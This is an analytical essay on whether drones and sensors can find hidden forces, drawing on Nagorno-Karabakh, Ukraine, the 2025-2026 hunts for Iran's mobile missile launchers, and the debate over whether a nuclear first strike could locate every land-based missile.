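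Azerbaijan's surprise attack probably did heavy damage to Armenia's forces on the first day, though perhaps less than a former Armenian commander said. The National's *Azerbaijan fixes up captured Armenian tanks from Nagorno-Karabakh war* quotes him as saying that his side lost half of its anti-aircraft resources and 40 percent of its artillery on the first morning. This is hard to reconcile with Azerbaijan's own announcements, which raised the number of air-defence targets destroyed only gradually, to 61 after ten days, and then cut it to 27. The commander also said that Armenia lost four Tor systems, but Oryx could document two.

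The advantage could also have been temporary. Armenia was already getting better at stopping drones by the end of the war, and a government that expects its lead to shrink has a reason to use it soon. In this case the lead lasted. *War Once More* (Janovsky, Dan and colleagues, 2022) documents a border war in which Azerbaijan again used TB2s extensively. In September 2023 Azerbaijan took the rest of Nagorno-Karabakh, and the Armenian troops there agreed to surrender all their weapons (Janovsky, Dan and colleagues, 2023, *Documenting Equipment Losses During The September 2023 Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict*).

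Hecht thinks drones matter strategically because they give a useful air force to states and armed groups that could never afford one. If so, more governments could gain a military advantage they are tempted to use. Calcara and colleagues disagree because drones in Nagorno-Karabakh favoured the richer side, which could also pay for jammers, artillery and trained crews.

Azerbaijan won without finding every target, and Armenia still fired ballistic missiles at it towards the end of the war. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the ability to destroy 22 targets a day would have been far from enough to justify starting a war.

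### Ukraine from 2022 to 2026

Ukraine is a harder test of concealment, because both sides have drones and air defences and have had years to adapt. In the first year and a half, drones mostly found targets for artillery. Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, reported in *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (Military Times, 2023) that by some accounts artillery was causing 80 to 90 percent of casualties.

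Then Ukraine ran short of shells and built drones instead. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, which draws on 38 interviews, reports that seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022. By 2025, more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million first-person-view (FPV) drones a year. An FPV drone is a small aircraft that an operator steers using goggles that show the view from its camera. Most fly into the target and explode.

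The dangerous zone grew deeper as the number of drones rose. In *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, Watling (2025) describes how Ukrainian officers were dividing up the battlefield by autumn 2025. The middle is a contested zone, usually about 15 kilometres across, where soldiers from both sides are mixed. The enemy's artillery and drone crews can affect the fighting from up to 30 kilometres beyond that zone. Watling estimates that Ukraine could systematically hit Russian forces in a belt about 30 kilometres deep. By mid-2026 its drones were regularly striking 30 to 100 kilometres behind the front, according to Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*.

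Drones and artillery have roughly swapped their shares of losses in Ukraine, with drones now causing most of them. Horowitz and his co-authors attribute 75 to 85 percent of casualties in the frontline zone to drones. Molloy credits drones with about 80 percent of casualties, 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed, and 86 percent of the targeting data that reaches Ukrainian commanders. The Spectator Australia's *The drone delusion* (2026) cites an estimate of 96 percent of Russian casualties for March 2026, which looks too high because Ukraine is still firing artillery and laying mines. The drones' share has clearly risen, but the exact numbers deserve some suspicion because drones film what they hit and a shortage of shells raises their share without making them any deadlier.

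These shares still don't measure how many soldiers the drones find. Suppose that in one week drones find five out of a hundred soldiers and kill four of them, and artillery kills one more at random. Drones would have caused 80 percent of the deaths without finding the other 95 soldiers. Drones can therefore cause a high share of casualties even when concealment works for most soldiers most of the time.

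### Strikes on the supply roads

The newest development is the mid-range strike drone, which Ukraine defines as a one-way attack drone with a range of 30 to 200 kilometres. One of them, the American Hornet, costs less than $10,000. Wong Yee Fay's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from the Singaporean research institute RSIS, reports that analysts identified 130 mid-range drone strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026, after a rise that began in January. That month, for the first time in years, Russia lost more ground in Ukraine than it gained.

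Around four strikes a day across southern and eastern Ukraine seems too few to stop an army's supplies, but analysts have presumably missed some, and the drones also do harm without hitting trucks. Some have dropped mines on highways, which led to travel restrictions on a section of the R-280 in May. Horowitz and his co-authors write that Russian forces can no longer use some roads that had been passable since 2022. They also credit Russia's setback to Ukrainian attacks on radars and jamming stations, which let other drones through, so the supply strikes were probably only part of the reason.

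Each of Russia's possible responses has a drawback. It could string nets over the highways, but both sides have flown FPV drones through holes and entrances in such nets. It could move its depots farther back, but its trucks would have to drive farther within the drones' range. It could guard every highway with mobile anti-aircraft teams, but it would need a great many of them.

These strikes endanger vehicles that were fairly safe in 2023. But a supply truck is much easier to find than a nuclear missile launcher, because it has to keep using the same few roads and any truck will do as a target. A large country can also keep its launchers well over 200 kilometres from a hostile border.

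### How much autonomy is in use?

The autonomy in these weapons is mostly terminal guidance. On Ukraine's TFL-1, for example, an operator picks the target, and the guidance system can finish the attack if jamming cuts the link. RSIS describes the mid-range drones as semi-autonomous, meaning they use AI to home in on their targets. A drone that cruised above a highway and chose which truck to hit would be more autonomous, but these accounts don't establish that Ukraine has used such drones on any scale.

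Drones attacking near the front hit their targets 10 to 20 percent of the time without terminal guidance and 70 to 80 percent of the time with it, according to interviews by CSIS. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports that Ukrainian officers told the British think tank RUSI that about 10 drones in a salvo of 100 to 150 typically get through to well-defended sites deep inside Russia. Those sites are not hidden, so the other drones fail because of the defences along the way.

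Ukrainian commanders want to take soldiers out of direct combat altogether and have people make only the decisions to attack. In December 2024, near Lyptsi, Ukrainian forces carried out their first assault without infantry, using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones, though people operated all of the robots remotely. CSIS found that swarms of drones that coordinate with one another had got no further than small experiments.

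Drones with AI guidance no longer need a link to an operator, which RSIS argues makes them immune to jamming, but they still need to detect their targets. CSIS lists sensor failures in harsh weather and trouble tracking camouflaged or fast-moving targets among the problems that were holding the technology back. Soldiers in Ukraine already rely on bad weather and camouflage for concealment.

### How both armies stay hidden

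Russian infantry now often approach Ukrainian lines in groups of two to five. Watling describes soldiers holding sheets or tents of heat-blocking material away from their bodies by handles, with a torch hanging between their legs to see their feet. A command post follows them with its own drone and directs them by radio to a hiding place near the Ukrainian positions, where they wait with enough food and water for several days. When the weather turns bad and enough Ukrainian drones are out of action, more troops rush forward on motorbikes and buggies, and sometimes in armoured vehicles.

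Ukrainian troops likewise advance and bring up supplies at night, in poor weather or under trees, and they hang nets over important roads.

Ukrainian drone crews expose themselves when they look for these groups. They have to search the ground in front of their lines very thoroughly to find a few men under a sheet, while the Russians try to locate the crews. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026) describes a Russian organisation, the Rubicon Centre, that specialises in killing drone operators and destroying jamming equipment. Hiders can therefore weaken the other side's sensing just by forcing it to search harder.

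The two sides also compete over radio. Early FPV drones sent analogue video, so a soldier with a portable receiver tuned to the right frequency could see what the drone was about to hit. Manufacturers then switched to digital links that jump between frequencies. In 2023 most of the drones used two frequency bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they were spread from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, so an army needed far more jammers to cover them, and Molloy reports that there are still gaps in coverage.

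Both sides have also started using drones controlled through an optical fibre that unspools behind them, so there is no radio link to jam or intercept.

Decoys, an older form of deception, still use up an attacker's ammunition. Oryx documents two loitering munitions that hit dummy Osa air-defence launchers in Nagorno-Karabakh.

### Is the battlefield transparent?

People who call the battlefield transparent usually mean that drones and other sensors detect so much that an army can no longer surprise its enemy. There is good evidence for this. Watling reports that Ukrainian forces routinely lay mines on the route of a Russian attack while the attackers are still assembling. Zagorodnyuk (2026), in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, treats the war as a revolution that is changing military doctrine.

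The other camp sees an old competition between hiders and finders. Calcara and colleagues trace it in air warfare back to the 1960s, when radar and guided missiles became so deadly that aircraft could survive only by avoiding detection. Each side has kept countering the other's latest equipment, and drones face the same pressures. Biddle makes a similar argument about ground combat. Russia and Ukraine each lost more than half of their original tanks in a year and a half, but Germany lost 113 percent of its starting number in 1943 alone, as factories replaced many of the losses, and few people thought the tank was obsolete then. Ukrainian artillery inflicted about eight casualties per hundred rounds, compared with about three in the Second World War and two in the First. Biddle regards this as steady growth in lethality and credits dispersal, cover and concealment with keeping it slow.

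Biddle's numbers fit the evidence from 2025 and 2026 poorly, because casualties per hundred shells can't measure a war in which drones do most of the killing. His explanation fits better, because the small groups, heat-blocking sheets and night-time supply runs are the kind of adaptation he described. According to Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, Soviet theorists expected a similar change in the 1980s, predicting that precise long-range weapons would break up large formations and leave small, scattered units to fight.

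Calcara and colleagues expected competent air defences to shoot down large drones like the TB2, which weigh more than 600 kilograms. Expensive air-defence missiles are a poor defence against FPV drones, which cost a few hundred or a few thousand dollars each. Russian jammers and other counter-drone weapons were bringing down about 10,000 Ukrainian drones a month in 2023, according to a RUSI report covered by Forces News, and Ukraine responded by building hundreds of times as many as before. Calcara and colleagues also concluded that drones alone can't make up for conventional inferiority. Ukraine has come closer to doing so than they expected, though it has also had artillery, Western weapons and a large army.

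So forces have kept finding new ways to hide, but each adaptation has left them able to do less. Ukraine planned its 2023 offensive around massed armour, infantry and artillery. Two years later, a typical Russian attack began with a few men walking slowly under a sheet. An essay in War on the Rocks suggests that technology may not be the only reason, since historians have argued that medieval cavalry dominated mainly because disciplined infantry had disappeared. Watling's account gives this some support. He describes a Russian army that undertrains its infantry, wastes their lives and fails to exploit the openings its drones create.

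### Does it favour attack or defence?

The side with the drones attacked and won in Nagorno-Karabakh, but in Ukraine drones have more often helped the defender, because an attacker has to leave cover and keep moving supplies forward across open ground. But according to the Saltzman Institute's summary, *Stephen Biddle in Foreign Affairs*, Biddle blamed the failure of Ukraine's 2023 offensive mainly on an orthodox Russian defence in depth. CNAS (2023) also cited the layered defences, along with poorly coordinated attacks and late deliveries of Western weapons, and cautioned against concluding that drones had made attacking almost impossible.

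Drones can also help an attacker by cutting off the defenders' supplies. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (August 2025) concluded that Russian drone attacks just behind the front were helping Russian troops advance on important towns. That December, Kirichenko wrote in *Russia has learned from Ukraine and is now winning the drone war* (2025) that Russia was ahead. Two months later Ukraine retook 78 square miles (about 200 square kilometres) in five days, and by May 2026 Russia was losing ground overall. The lead had shifted from Russia to Ukraine in about half a year, while both sides used much the same kinds of weapons.

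The advantage therefore seems to go to whichever army can blind the other's drones for a while. Watling describes Ukrainian units that have begun to attack this way. They watch the ground from which Russian guns and drones operate, suppress Russian surveillance of the area they want, cut it off from supplies, and only then send in troops to clear it. Each operation usually takes five to ten days and captures one sector.

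Neither army has turned a lead of this kind into a rapid breakthrough. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, who follow the war up to May 2026, find that Russia has become much better at locating small moving targets and suppressing Ukrainian troops, but still struggles to turn these improvements into decisive advances.

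## What happened when Iran's mobile missile launchers were hunted?

Israel and the United States found and destroyed many of Iran's mobile launchers in June 2025 and again in early 2026. But they never came close to finding all of them, and they still disagree about how many they destroyed. Although these were conventional wars against a country without nuclear weapons, they are the closest test so far of whether an attacker can find hidden mobile missiles.

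Earlier hunts for mobile launchers had gone badly. In the 1991 Gulf War, American-led forces searched for the trucks from which Iraq was firing Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Noël and Tenenbaum (2026) write in *La fureur tombée du ciel*, a French study of the 2026 air war, that the search was in vain. In *Race to the Bottom* (Missile Matters, 2026), the missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann writes that the 1991 hunt and another in Iraq in 2003 had limited results. He says Israel's 2025 campaign was arguably the first to hit launchers from the air on a large scale.

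### June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the fighting lasted 12 days. Two days before the attack, Iran had announced that it was ready to answer any strike immediately with hundreds of ballistic missiles. Instead, it first responded about six hours after the opening strikes, by launching over 100 drones. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Edition* (2025) judged that Iran had little choice but to start with drones, because Israeli agents had used drones smuggled into the country to disable a significant number of missile launchers. By the next day, though, Iran was firing ballistic missiles at Israel.

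Israel also controlled the air. It had attacked Iran's best air defences, Russian S-300 systems, in April and October 2024, and it destroyed more radars in the first hours of the war. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts*, Israel claimed within a few days that it had full aerial superiority and had destroyed 120 launchers, about a third of Iran's force. An Israeli navigator quoted by Noël and Tenenbaum said that Iran did not fire a single anti-aircraft missile at Israeli fighters during the war.

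Control of the air let Israel keep armed drones over the launch areas constantly. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* describes how these drones found and hit many launchers, some shortly before they were due to fire. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reported that the strikes also pushed launch units out of western Iran, the part nearest Israel, and that by 18 June Iran was trying to fire from around Isfahan, in the centre of the country.

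Iran still fired about 500 missiles, although in smaller and less organized salvos than in October 2024. Binnie pointed out in *Israeli targeting of Iran's ballistic missiles raises questions* that Israel initially left some known bases within range alone while it bombed less urgent targets. That was tolerable in a conventional war, but an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power could hardly do the same.

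Noël and Tenenbaum estimate that Iran lost 50 to 65 percent of its launchers over the whole war. If 120 launchers were a third of the force, Iran had about 360 and would have finished with between 125 and 180. Yet eight months later, in the next war, Israel estimated that Iran had 500. Iran may have built or repaired hundreds of launchers in the meantime, and the two counts may cover different types, but Israel may also have missed a large part of the force in 2025.

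### How the hunters worked in 2026

The second war began on 28 February 2026 and ended in a ceasefire on 8 April. Iran kept many of its launchers in "missile cities", networks of tunnels deep inside mountains. The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* describes how a crew fired a missile. The crew loaded the missile and entered the flight data inside the tunnel, which could take as little as an hour, and then drove to a firing site. It could fire within 10 minutes at a site where it had trained, but might need 30 minutes more on a roadside or in a field, because the soldiers had to steady the truck and do extra calculations. Once the missile launched, satellites detected its heat and passed the location to aircraft overhead.

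This search was much easier than picking 50 launchers out of 200,000 vehicles, because aircraft mainly had to watch a limited number of base entrances. From the first day, they circled above the known bases and waited for launchers to come out. Hoffmann credits intelligence gathered before the war on the bases and the routes out of them, along with the many drones that flew over Iran almost unopposed. Israel and the United States also appear to have collapsed some entrances to force crews through the ones they were watching.

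Iran tried to escape this by scattering launchers around the countryside in barns, in thickets and under bridges. The scattered launchers still needed trucks to bring them new missiles, and the trucks could reveal their positions. Hilotin (2026), in *Iranian ballistic missile launchers taken out in US strikes*, describes thermal footage of American strikes on launchers under bridges and trees and in towns. The footage shows only the hiding places that failed. Such footage can also be mislabelled, as Defence Blog's *U.S. military hits SA-5 launcher near Iranian nuke plant* reports of an American strike video in which one "ballistic missile launcher" was actually an air-defence launcher.

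As targets in the open became scarce, the attackers turned to the tunnels. Noël and Tenenbaum write that some are under 500 metres of granite, beyond the reach of even the largest American bunker-busting bomb. Aircraft hit more than 75 percent of the entrances, but Iran reopened them within hours with bulldozers, so the aircraft had to keep returning. Officials cited in a New York Times article, republished by the Oman Observer as *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), said that American commanders chose to seal many entrances instead of trying to destroy whole sites, partly to save bunker-busters for possible wars with China or North Korea.

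### How many launchers did they destroy?

| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Israel | About 300 launchers "neutralized" |
| 5 March | Israel | Over 60 percent destroyed |
| 11 March | Israel | One third destroyed, one third unusable, about 160 of 500 left |
| Mid-March | Israel | Fewer than 150 still able to fire at Israel |
| Late March | Israel | Over 335 "neutralized", or 70 percent of launch capacity |
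| Early April | Israel | 20 to 25 percent operational |
| Early April | United States | About half intact |
| Early May | United States | 70 to 75 percent of mobile launchers retained |

Israel's count rose very quickly and then almost stopped. Its air force claimed 300 launchers on 3 March, or about 75 a day, in a post quoted in All Israel News' *Pace of Iranian missile strikes plummets* (2026). Later in the month, a senior officer gave a total of 335 in Arab News' *US can only confirm a third of Iran’s missile arsenal destroyed*, which adds fewer than two a day over the next three weeks or so. The Express Tribune's *Iran’s missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026) reported the slowdown by 13 March, when two Western assessments also put the losses at 60 percent. The launchers that were easy to find had presumably been lost first, and Israeli officials privately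 admitted that the last 30 percent would be harder.

The launchers Israel counted as "neutralized" included damaged ones as well as destroyed ones. *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) reports that, as of 11 March, strikes had destroyed about a third of the launchers and damaged another third enough to make them unusable. JINSA's *Operations Epic Fury and Roaring Lion* (2026) describes the second group only as inoperable in "unspecified ways", so about half of the launchers counted as neutralized might one day work again.

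The argument became public in early April. Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say* that American intelligence estimated that about half of the launchers were intact, while Israeli military officials said that only 20 to 25 percent were operational. The figures differed partly because Israel excluded launchers that strikes had trapped in tunnels, while the United States included them, according to Israel Hayom's *50% of Iran's missile launchers remain intact* (2026).

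Half of 500 launchers is 250, and 20 to 25 percent is 100 to 125, which leaves a gap of 125 to 150. In March Israel had classed about 165 launchers as unusable but not destroyed, so buried and damaged launchers could account for the whole gap. An Israeli officer estimating how many missiles might arrive that night needed the number of operational launchers, while anyone assessing what Iran would have left after the war needed the number still intact.

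The American estimate then rose. In early May, a US official said Iran still had about 75 percent of its prewar mobile launchers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump’s Hormuz blockade for months* (2026). Assessments described in the Oman Observer put the figure at about 70 percent and found that Iran had regained access to roughly 90 percent of its underground missile sites. Digging out buried launchers can't fully explain the rise, because the April figure probably already included them. Iran may have repaired some launchers, the two figures may cover different types of launcher, or the earlier estimates may have overstated losses.

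The administration rejected these reports. FDD's *Evaluating the Damage to Iran's Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026) also disputes them and estimates that Iran lost about half of its launchers, though it concedes that nobody outside government knows how many were destroyed and how many were merely out of reach. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign, told the Senate that the leaked figures were "not accurate" but offered no others.

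The May estimates come from anonymous officials and should be treated with some caution, but they fit Israel's own figures better than they first appear to. Israel judged on 11 March that strikes had destroyed only a third of the force outright, which would have left two-thirds to dig out or repair. My best reading would be wrong if the baseline of 500, itself an estimate, is wrong.

Iran continued to recover after that, and satellite images showed it quickly rebuilding underground missile bases, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran rapidly rebuilds missile sites, key infrastructure despite months of airstrikes* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026) reports that American intelligence estimated in November that Iran had between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles, but that officials had low confidence in this range because the missiles were so hard to track.

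### Why did Iran fire so much less?

Launches are easier to count than launchers because the country under attack can track the missiles on radar. The United Arab Emirates counted 165 ballistic missiles in the first two days of the war, then 9, 12 and 3 on the next three days. Launches at Israel fell from about 90 on the first day to about 20 on the fourth. American officials often cited a drop of around 90 percent as proof that they were winning.

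The loss of launchers can't fully explain the fall in launches. The number of missiles fired at the Emirates fell 90 percent, from about 82 a day at first to eight a day afterwards. If launches had fallen in proportion to launchers, a 60 percent loss of launchers would have left about 33 missiles a day.

Part of the drop in launches was probably planned. Noël and Tenenbaum describe an opening barrage of two or three days, fired under orders that provincial commanders had received in advance. No country with 2,500 missiles could have kept up that pace for long, so measuring the drop from the first two days overstates the attackers' success.

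Iran's command was also in disarray. The opening strikes killed the supreme leader and many senior commanders, and Hoffmann thinks small units had to follow plans approved beforehand. Iran's salvos were smaller and less coordinated than in 2025. When drones hit ports in Oman, Iran's foreign minister said this had not been Tehran's choice and blamed units acting on general instructions.

Fear kept other launchers underground. JINSA notes that Israeli officials told reporters Iran was reluctant to bring launchers out of the tunnels, and that by mid-March the officials thought it was attempting fewer launches to avoid detection. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, March 24, 2026* (2026) reports an Israeli claim that some crews had refused to go to their launch sites. Israel had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, since one expert in the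 Irish Times article put the life expectancy of a launcher crew at a few days.

Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment suggested in mid-March that Iran might also be rationing its missile fire, slowing its launches and using more drones to preserve its launchers. Later launches support him. They levelled off at about 21 a day against Gulf targets in the second week instead of continuing to fall towards zero, and Iran fired 15 ballistic missiles at the Emirates on a single day in late March.

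A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. Hoffmann estimated that Iran had fired 600 to 700 ballistic missiles by 4 March, and Noël and Tenenbaum's estimates for the whole war add up to between 1,300 and 1,800. That leaves 600 to 1,200 for the last 35 days, or about 17 to 34 a day. With 160 working launchers, each would have fired only once every five to nine days on average. Most were idle on any given day, whether to save missiles or to avoid being destroyed.

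All of these causes were at work in the first week, and nobody can separate their effects using public data. The steady rate of fire later on looks more like deliberate restraint than the collapse of the force.

### What did AI do?

There is good evidence that Israel uses AI in targeting, but much less evidence that it used AI to find Iran's launchers. Noël and Tenenbaum name four Israeli programs, Habsora, Lavender, Where's Daddy and Fire Factory, which sped up some targeting tasks, especially after October 2023. They don't link any of these programs to a particular launcher or to the launcher hunt as a whole.

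They give at least as much credit to ordinary reforms. In 2006 Israel destroyed dozens of rocket launchers in Lebanon within hours, thanks to years of intelligence work, but it could not locate the short-range rockets and often reached moving targets too late. Afterwards it added staff, simplified its procedures, loosened its rules on when to fire and let more junior officers decide. These changes would have shortened the kill chain even without new software.

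AI probably helped to sort images and combine reports during the hunt, since such tools are made for this, but how much it helped is unknown. It is also unclear how autonomous the attacks were. Drones "locating and striking" launchers could mean anything from an operator watching a video feed to software recognizing trucks. The published accounts don't establish that any weapon chose a launcher by itself.

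### What carries over to a nuclear force

The two campaigns showed that aircraft can hunt mobile launchers, contrary to the old assumption. A state that loses control of its airspace, and keeps its launchers in tunnels that its enemy has mapped, can expect to lose many launchers when they come out. It is much harder to conclude from this that an attacker could disarm a nuclear power.

The 2026 campaign is a poor model for a first strike on a nuclear force, mainly because the hunters had 40 days. In the first five, when they were destroying launchers fastest, Iran fired 600 or 700 ballistic missiles. An attack on a nuclear force has to succeed before the other side fires, so destroying 60 percent of the launchers in the first week would be a catastrophe for the attacker. The covert drone attack of June 2025 is a better model because it disabled launchers before their crews could use them,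 but it gave Israel only hours, and Iran had hundreds of missiles left to fire.

Suppression is also much less useful against nuclear weapons. Keeping an Iranian crew in its tunnel helped Israel even if the launcher was undamaged, because Israel's defences then had fewer missiles to intercept. A nuclear launcher behind a blocked entrance is still a threat, and a bulldozer may free it within a few hours. The attacker would have to keep every entrance closed throughout the conflict. Using nuclear warheads would make some tunnels easier to destroy, but the attacker would then be fighting a nuclear war.

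Iran's launchers also had to expose themselves repeatedly. If each trip out of a tunnel carried a one in five risk of destruction, a crew would have about an 11 percent chance of surviving ten trips (0.8^10). A nuclear crew may need to make only one trip, which it would have an 80 percent chance of surviving.

The attacker must also know when it has destroyed all the launchers. Israel and the United States had drones overhead for weeks, excellent spies and many satellites, yet their estimates of the share of launchers Iran had left ranged from 20 to 75 percent. A president deciding whether to strike first would have to rely on similar estimates, without a month of bombing to correct them.

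In some ways, nuclear forces look more vulnerable than Iran's. Pakistan and India, for example, each have far fewer mobile launchers than the 500 that Israel attributed to Iran. Nuclear launchers that stay in garrison in peacetime would be easy targets for a surprise attack. Good air defences and a large territory help protect launchers, but not every nuclear state has them.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute considers a similar campaign against China infeasible. But in *Shallow Ramparts* it judges that North Korea's air defences are as bad as Iran's or worse, and that sitting out an attack in mountain bases would fail there too. North Korea has hundreds of mobile launchers, and it could easily conclude from Iran's experience that it should send them into the field early in a crisis and fire first.

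## Could a first strike find every land-based nuclear missile?

A first strike on Russia or China would very probably miss some land-based missiles. The United States could destroy most of their silos, if the missiles were still inside, and perhaps many of their mobile launchers, but even a few surviving missiles could destroy several American cities. North Korea is more exposed because it is small and has weak air defences. No country has attempted a nuclear first strike, so these judgements rest on computer models, declassified history and conventional wars such as the one against Iran.

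### How accurate warheads changed the odds

Lieber and Press make the best-known case that nuclear forces are becoming vulnerable. In their model, the number of surviving silos falls from 42 in 1985 to none in 2018, mostly because of better accuracy. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), a Belfer Center summary of the same research, puts one submarine warhead's chance of destroying a silo at 9 percent in 1985 and about 90 percent in 2017. Their 2018 article puts the later figure at 80 percent. Even at 90 percent, two warheads per silo would leave two silos intact, so the fall to none must also depend on other improvements.

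Attackers can now aim more warheads at each silo. They used to gain little by sending more than two, because a nuclear explosion can destroy other warheads on their way to the same target, which planners call fratricide. The second warhead has to arrive at least 3 to 5 seconds after the first, or the first explosion may destroy it or knock it off course. But 6 to 8 seconds after the first explosion, a dust cloud forms over the silo, and even small particles can destroy a warhead flying through them at high speed. That leaves time for a second warhead but hardly for a third, so even if the first warhead missed, its dust protected the silo from later ones.

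Lieber and Press argue that American warheads now hardly ever miss. Most failures come from a faulty booster, guidance system or warhead, so there is no explosion near the silo to raise dust. If each warhead has an independent 80 percent chance of success, firing three at each of the 200 silos would leave one or two intact, and firing four would probably leave none.

The United States can also quickly assign a malfunctioning missile's target to another missile. In the 1990s it equipped its land-based launch centres to do this within minutes, and in the early 2000s it did the same for its submarines, though Lieber and Press don't know whether American war plans make full use of this ability. A new fuse on submarine warheads also compensates for small errors by adjusting the height of the explosion. If a warhead is about to fall short, the fuse lets it fly lower, and therefore farther, before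 it explodes. Without this fuse, more than half of the warheads on American submarines would be too weak to attack silos.

Russian missiles seem much less effective against silos than American missiles are. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* describes simulated Russian attacks on the roughly 400 American silo missiles. About 205 missiles survived the smallest attack and about 102 survived the largest, even though in the simulation every Russian missile worked and no warhead was disabled by another's explosion. Silos may therefore be vulnerable mainly to attack by the United States.

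The attacker also has to hit the silos before the missiles launch. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* points out that missiles in silos can be launched on shorter notice than any other nuclear weapons. If Russia launched its missiles on warning of an attack, even a perfectly accurate strike would destroy only empty silos.

### Watching North Korea's roads

Lieber and Press used mapping software to estimate how much of North Korea's road network the United States could watch for hidden weapons. They found that U.S. radar satellites could image the roads around North Korean missile bases at least every 90 minutes, but a truck could drive too far between images for satellites alone to track it. Their argument relies more on drones. Some would watch from outside North Korea's airspace and stealthy ones from inside it, and together they could watch the entire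 road network indefinitely.

Lieber and Press think this understates US capabilities because their analysis left out optical satellites, ground sensors and allied satellites. The United States has also launched hundreds of reconnaissance satellites since then, so the gaps are presumably shorter. But even a drone that can see every road has to distinguish a launcher from a fuel tanker, and it can't see into a tunnel.

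North Korea is also a relatively easy country to search. In *Article Review 88* (2017), the political scientist Jan Ludvik pointed out that Lieber and Press acknowledge in a footnote that their result doesn't apply directly to much bigger countries. China is about 80 times the size of North Korea and Russia about 140 times. Both also have air defences that could shoot down many of the drones.

### Did the United States track Soviet launchers?

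If satellites can't follow a launcher across a large country, intercepted messages might still reveal its location. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) argues that American intelligence has repeatedly found targets that outside experts thought couldn't be found. In the 1950s, most analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, thought the United States didn't know where Soviet air bases were. Meanwhile, American intelligence officers were interviewing more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union, including prisoners of war and German scientists, and comparing their accounts with German wartime photographs. Andrew Marshall, one of the few RAND analysts who knew about the intelligence, wrote in 1960 that Soviet bombers took six to eight hours to load and were "just sitting ducks".

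The next problem was mobile missiles such as the SS-25, a long-range missile carried on a truck, which the Soviet Union deployed in 1985. In July of that year, a US presidential directive urgently ordered a programme to attack such targets. According to a declassified history by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, the programme aimed to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the force. Destroying that share would have reduced the damage from a nuclear war, but it would not have disarmed the Soviet Union.

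An SS-25 launcher travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a supply truck with a field kitchen, and at least one security vehicle. Long and Green describe two ways analysts could have used the convoy's radio messages to locate it. If several receivers picked up the same signal, analysts could estimate its origin, but satellites alone could narrow this only to an area several kilometres across. Analysts could get an exact position by reading the messages if a crew reported reaching "Location XYZ" and they already knew which clearing that meant. Learning the meaning of each name could take years, so the work had to begin long before a crisis.

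How well this worked is still largely secret. The NSA history has two pages on the agency's contribution, but censors removed all of it. A Russian officer wrote that the United States had located Soviet missile trains by intercepting coded radio signals, but he was citing the Western press. Long and Green acknowledge that the evidence is only suggestive and take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any given time. The record makes it hard to believe that mobile missiles were ever impossible to find, but it doesn't show that the United States could have found even half of them at once.

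Sceptics usually cite the failed hunt for Iraqi Scuds in 1991, when about 1,500 sorties against launchers produced no confirmed kills. Long and Green think this is a poor comparison because the United States had not mapped the hiding places beforehand. A Scud is also easier to move and hide than an SS-25, since it weighs less than half as much. Pilots with conventional bombs had to find each launcher's exact location, and they took few risks because the missiles could not reach the United States.

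Iraqi crews also gave American listeners little to intercept, because they received orders by landline or courier. A nuclear force could do the same, but Long and Green argue that such a force would be slow to retaliate and might never receive the order if the attack killed the leaders or cut the lines. The government could let crews decide when to fire, but that is dangerous for other reasons. Long and Green's argument seems right for a country that wants to retaliate within minutes. A country willing to wait for days could accept much slower communications, although the attacker would then have days to keep hunting.

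Long and Green also list equipment that didn't exist in 1991. The RQ-170, a stealthy American drone, has flown over Iran and Pakistan undetected, although one crashed in Iran in 2011. A system first used in Iraq combines signals from the ground, aircraft and satellites to locate a phone in real time. Ground sensors have become small enough to disguise as rocks, and tracking tags small enough to hide in a pill bottle.

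Bracken argued in 2020 that better tracking of mobile missiles, combined with massive cyberattacks and with conventional and nuclear strikes, was making a first strike a plausible threat for the first time since the 1980s. He expects rapid progress because the technology comes mostly from commercial companies. He also reports that American and British nuclear planners were very worried about tracking and cyberattacks. Their concern is evidence that the threat is serious, but not of how many launchers anyone could find.

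But Bracken wrote in 2026 that no technological advantage lasts very long, because rivals copy it or counter it. A launcher force could therefore undo years of an enemy's work by changing its routes and codes, though its commanders might not know they needed to.

### The critics and their answers

Lieber and Press published their 2018 article in *Physics and Society*, a newsletter of the American Physical Society, and several physicists objected. Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald, both then at MIT, accepted that silos had become more vulnerable but thought this mattered little, since only the United States and Russia kept a large share of their weapons in them. They found the argument about sensors much weaker, because Lieber and Press had listed ways that searchers were improving without comparing them with what hiders could do, such as jamming the sensors or attacking satellites.

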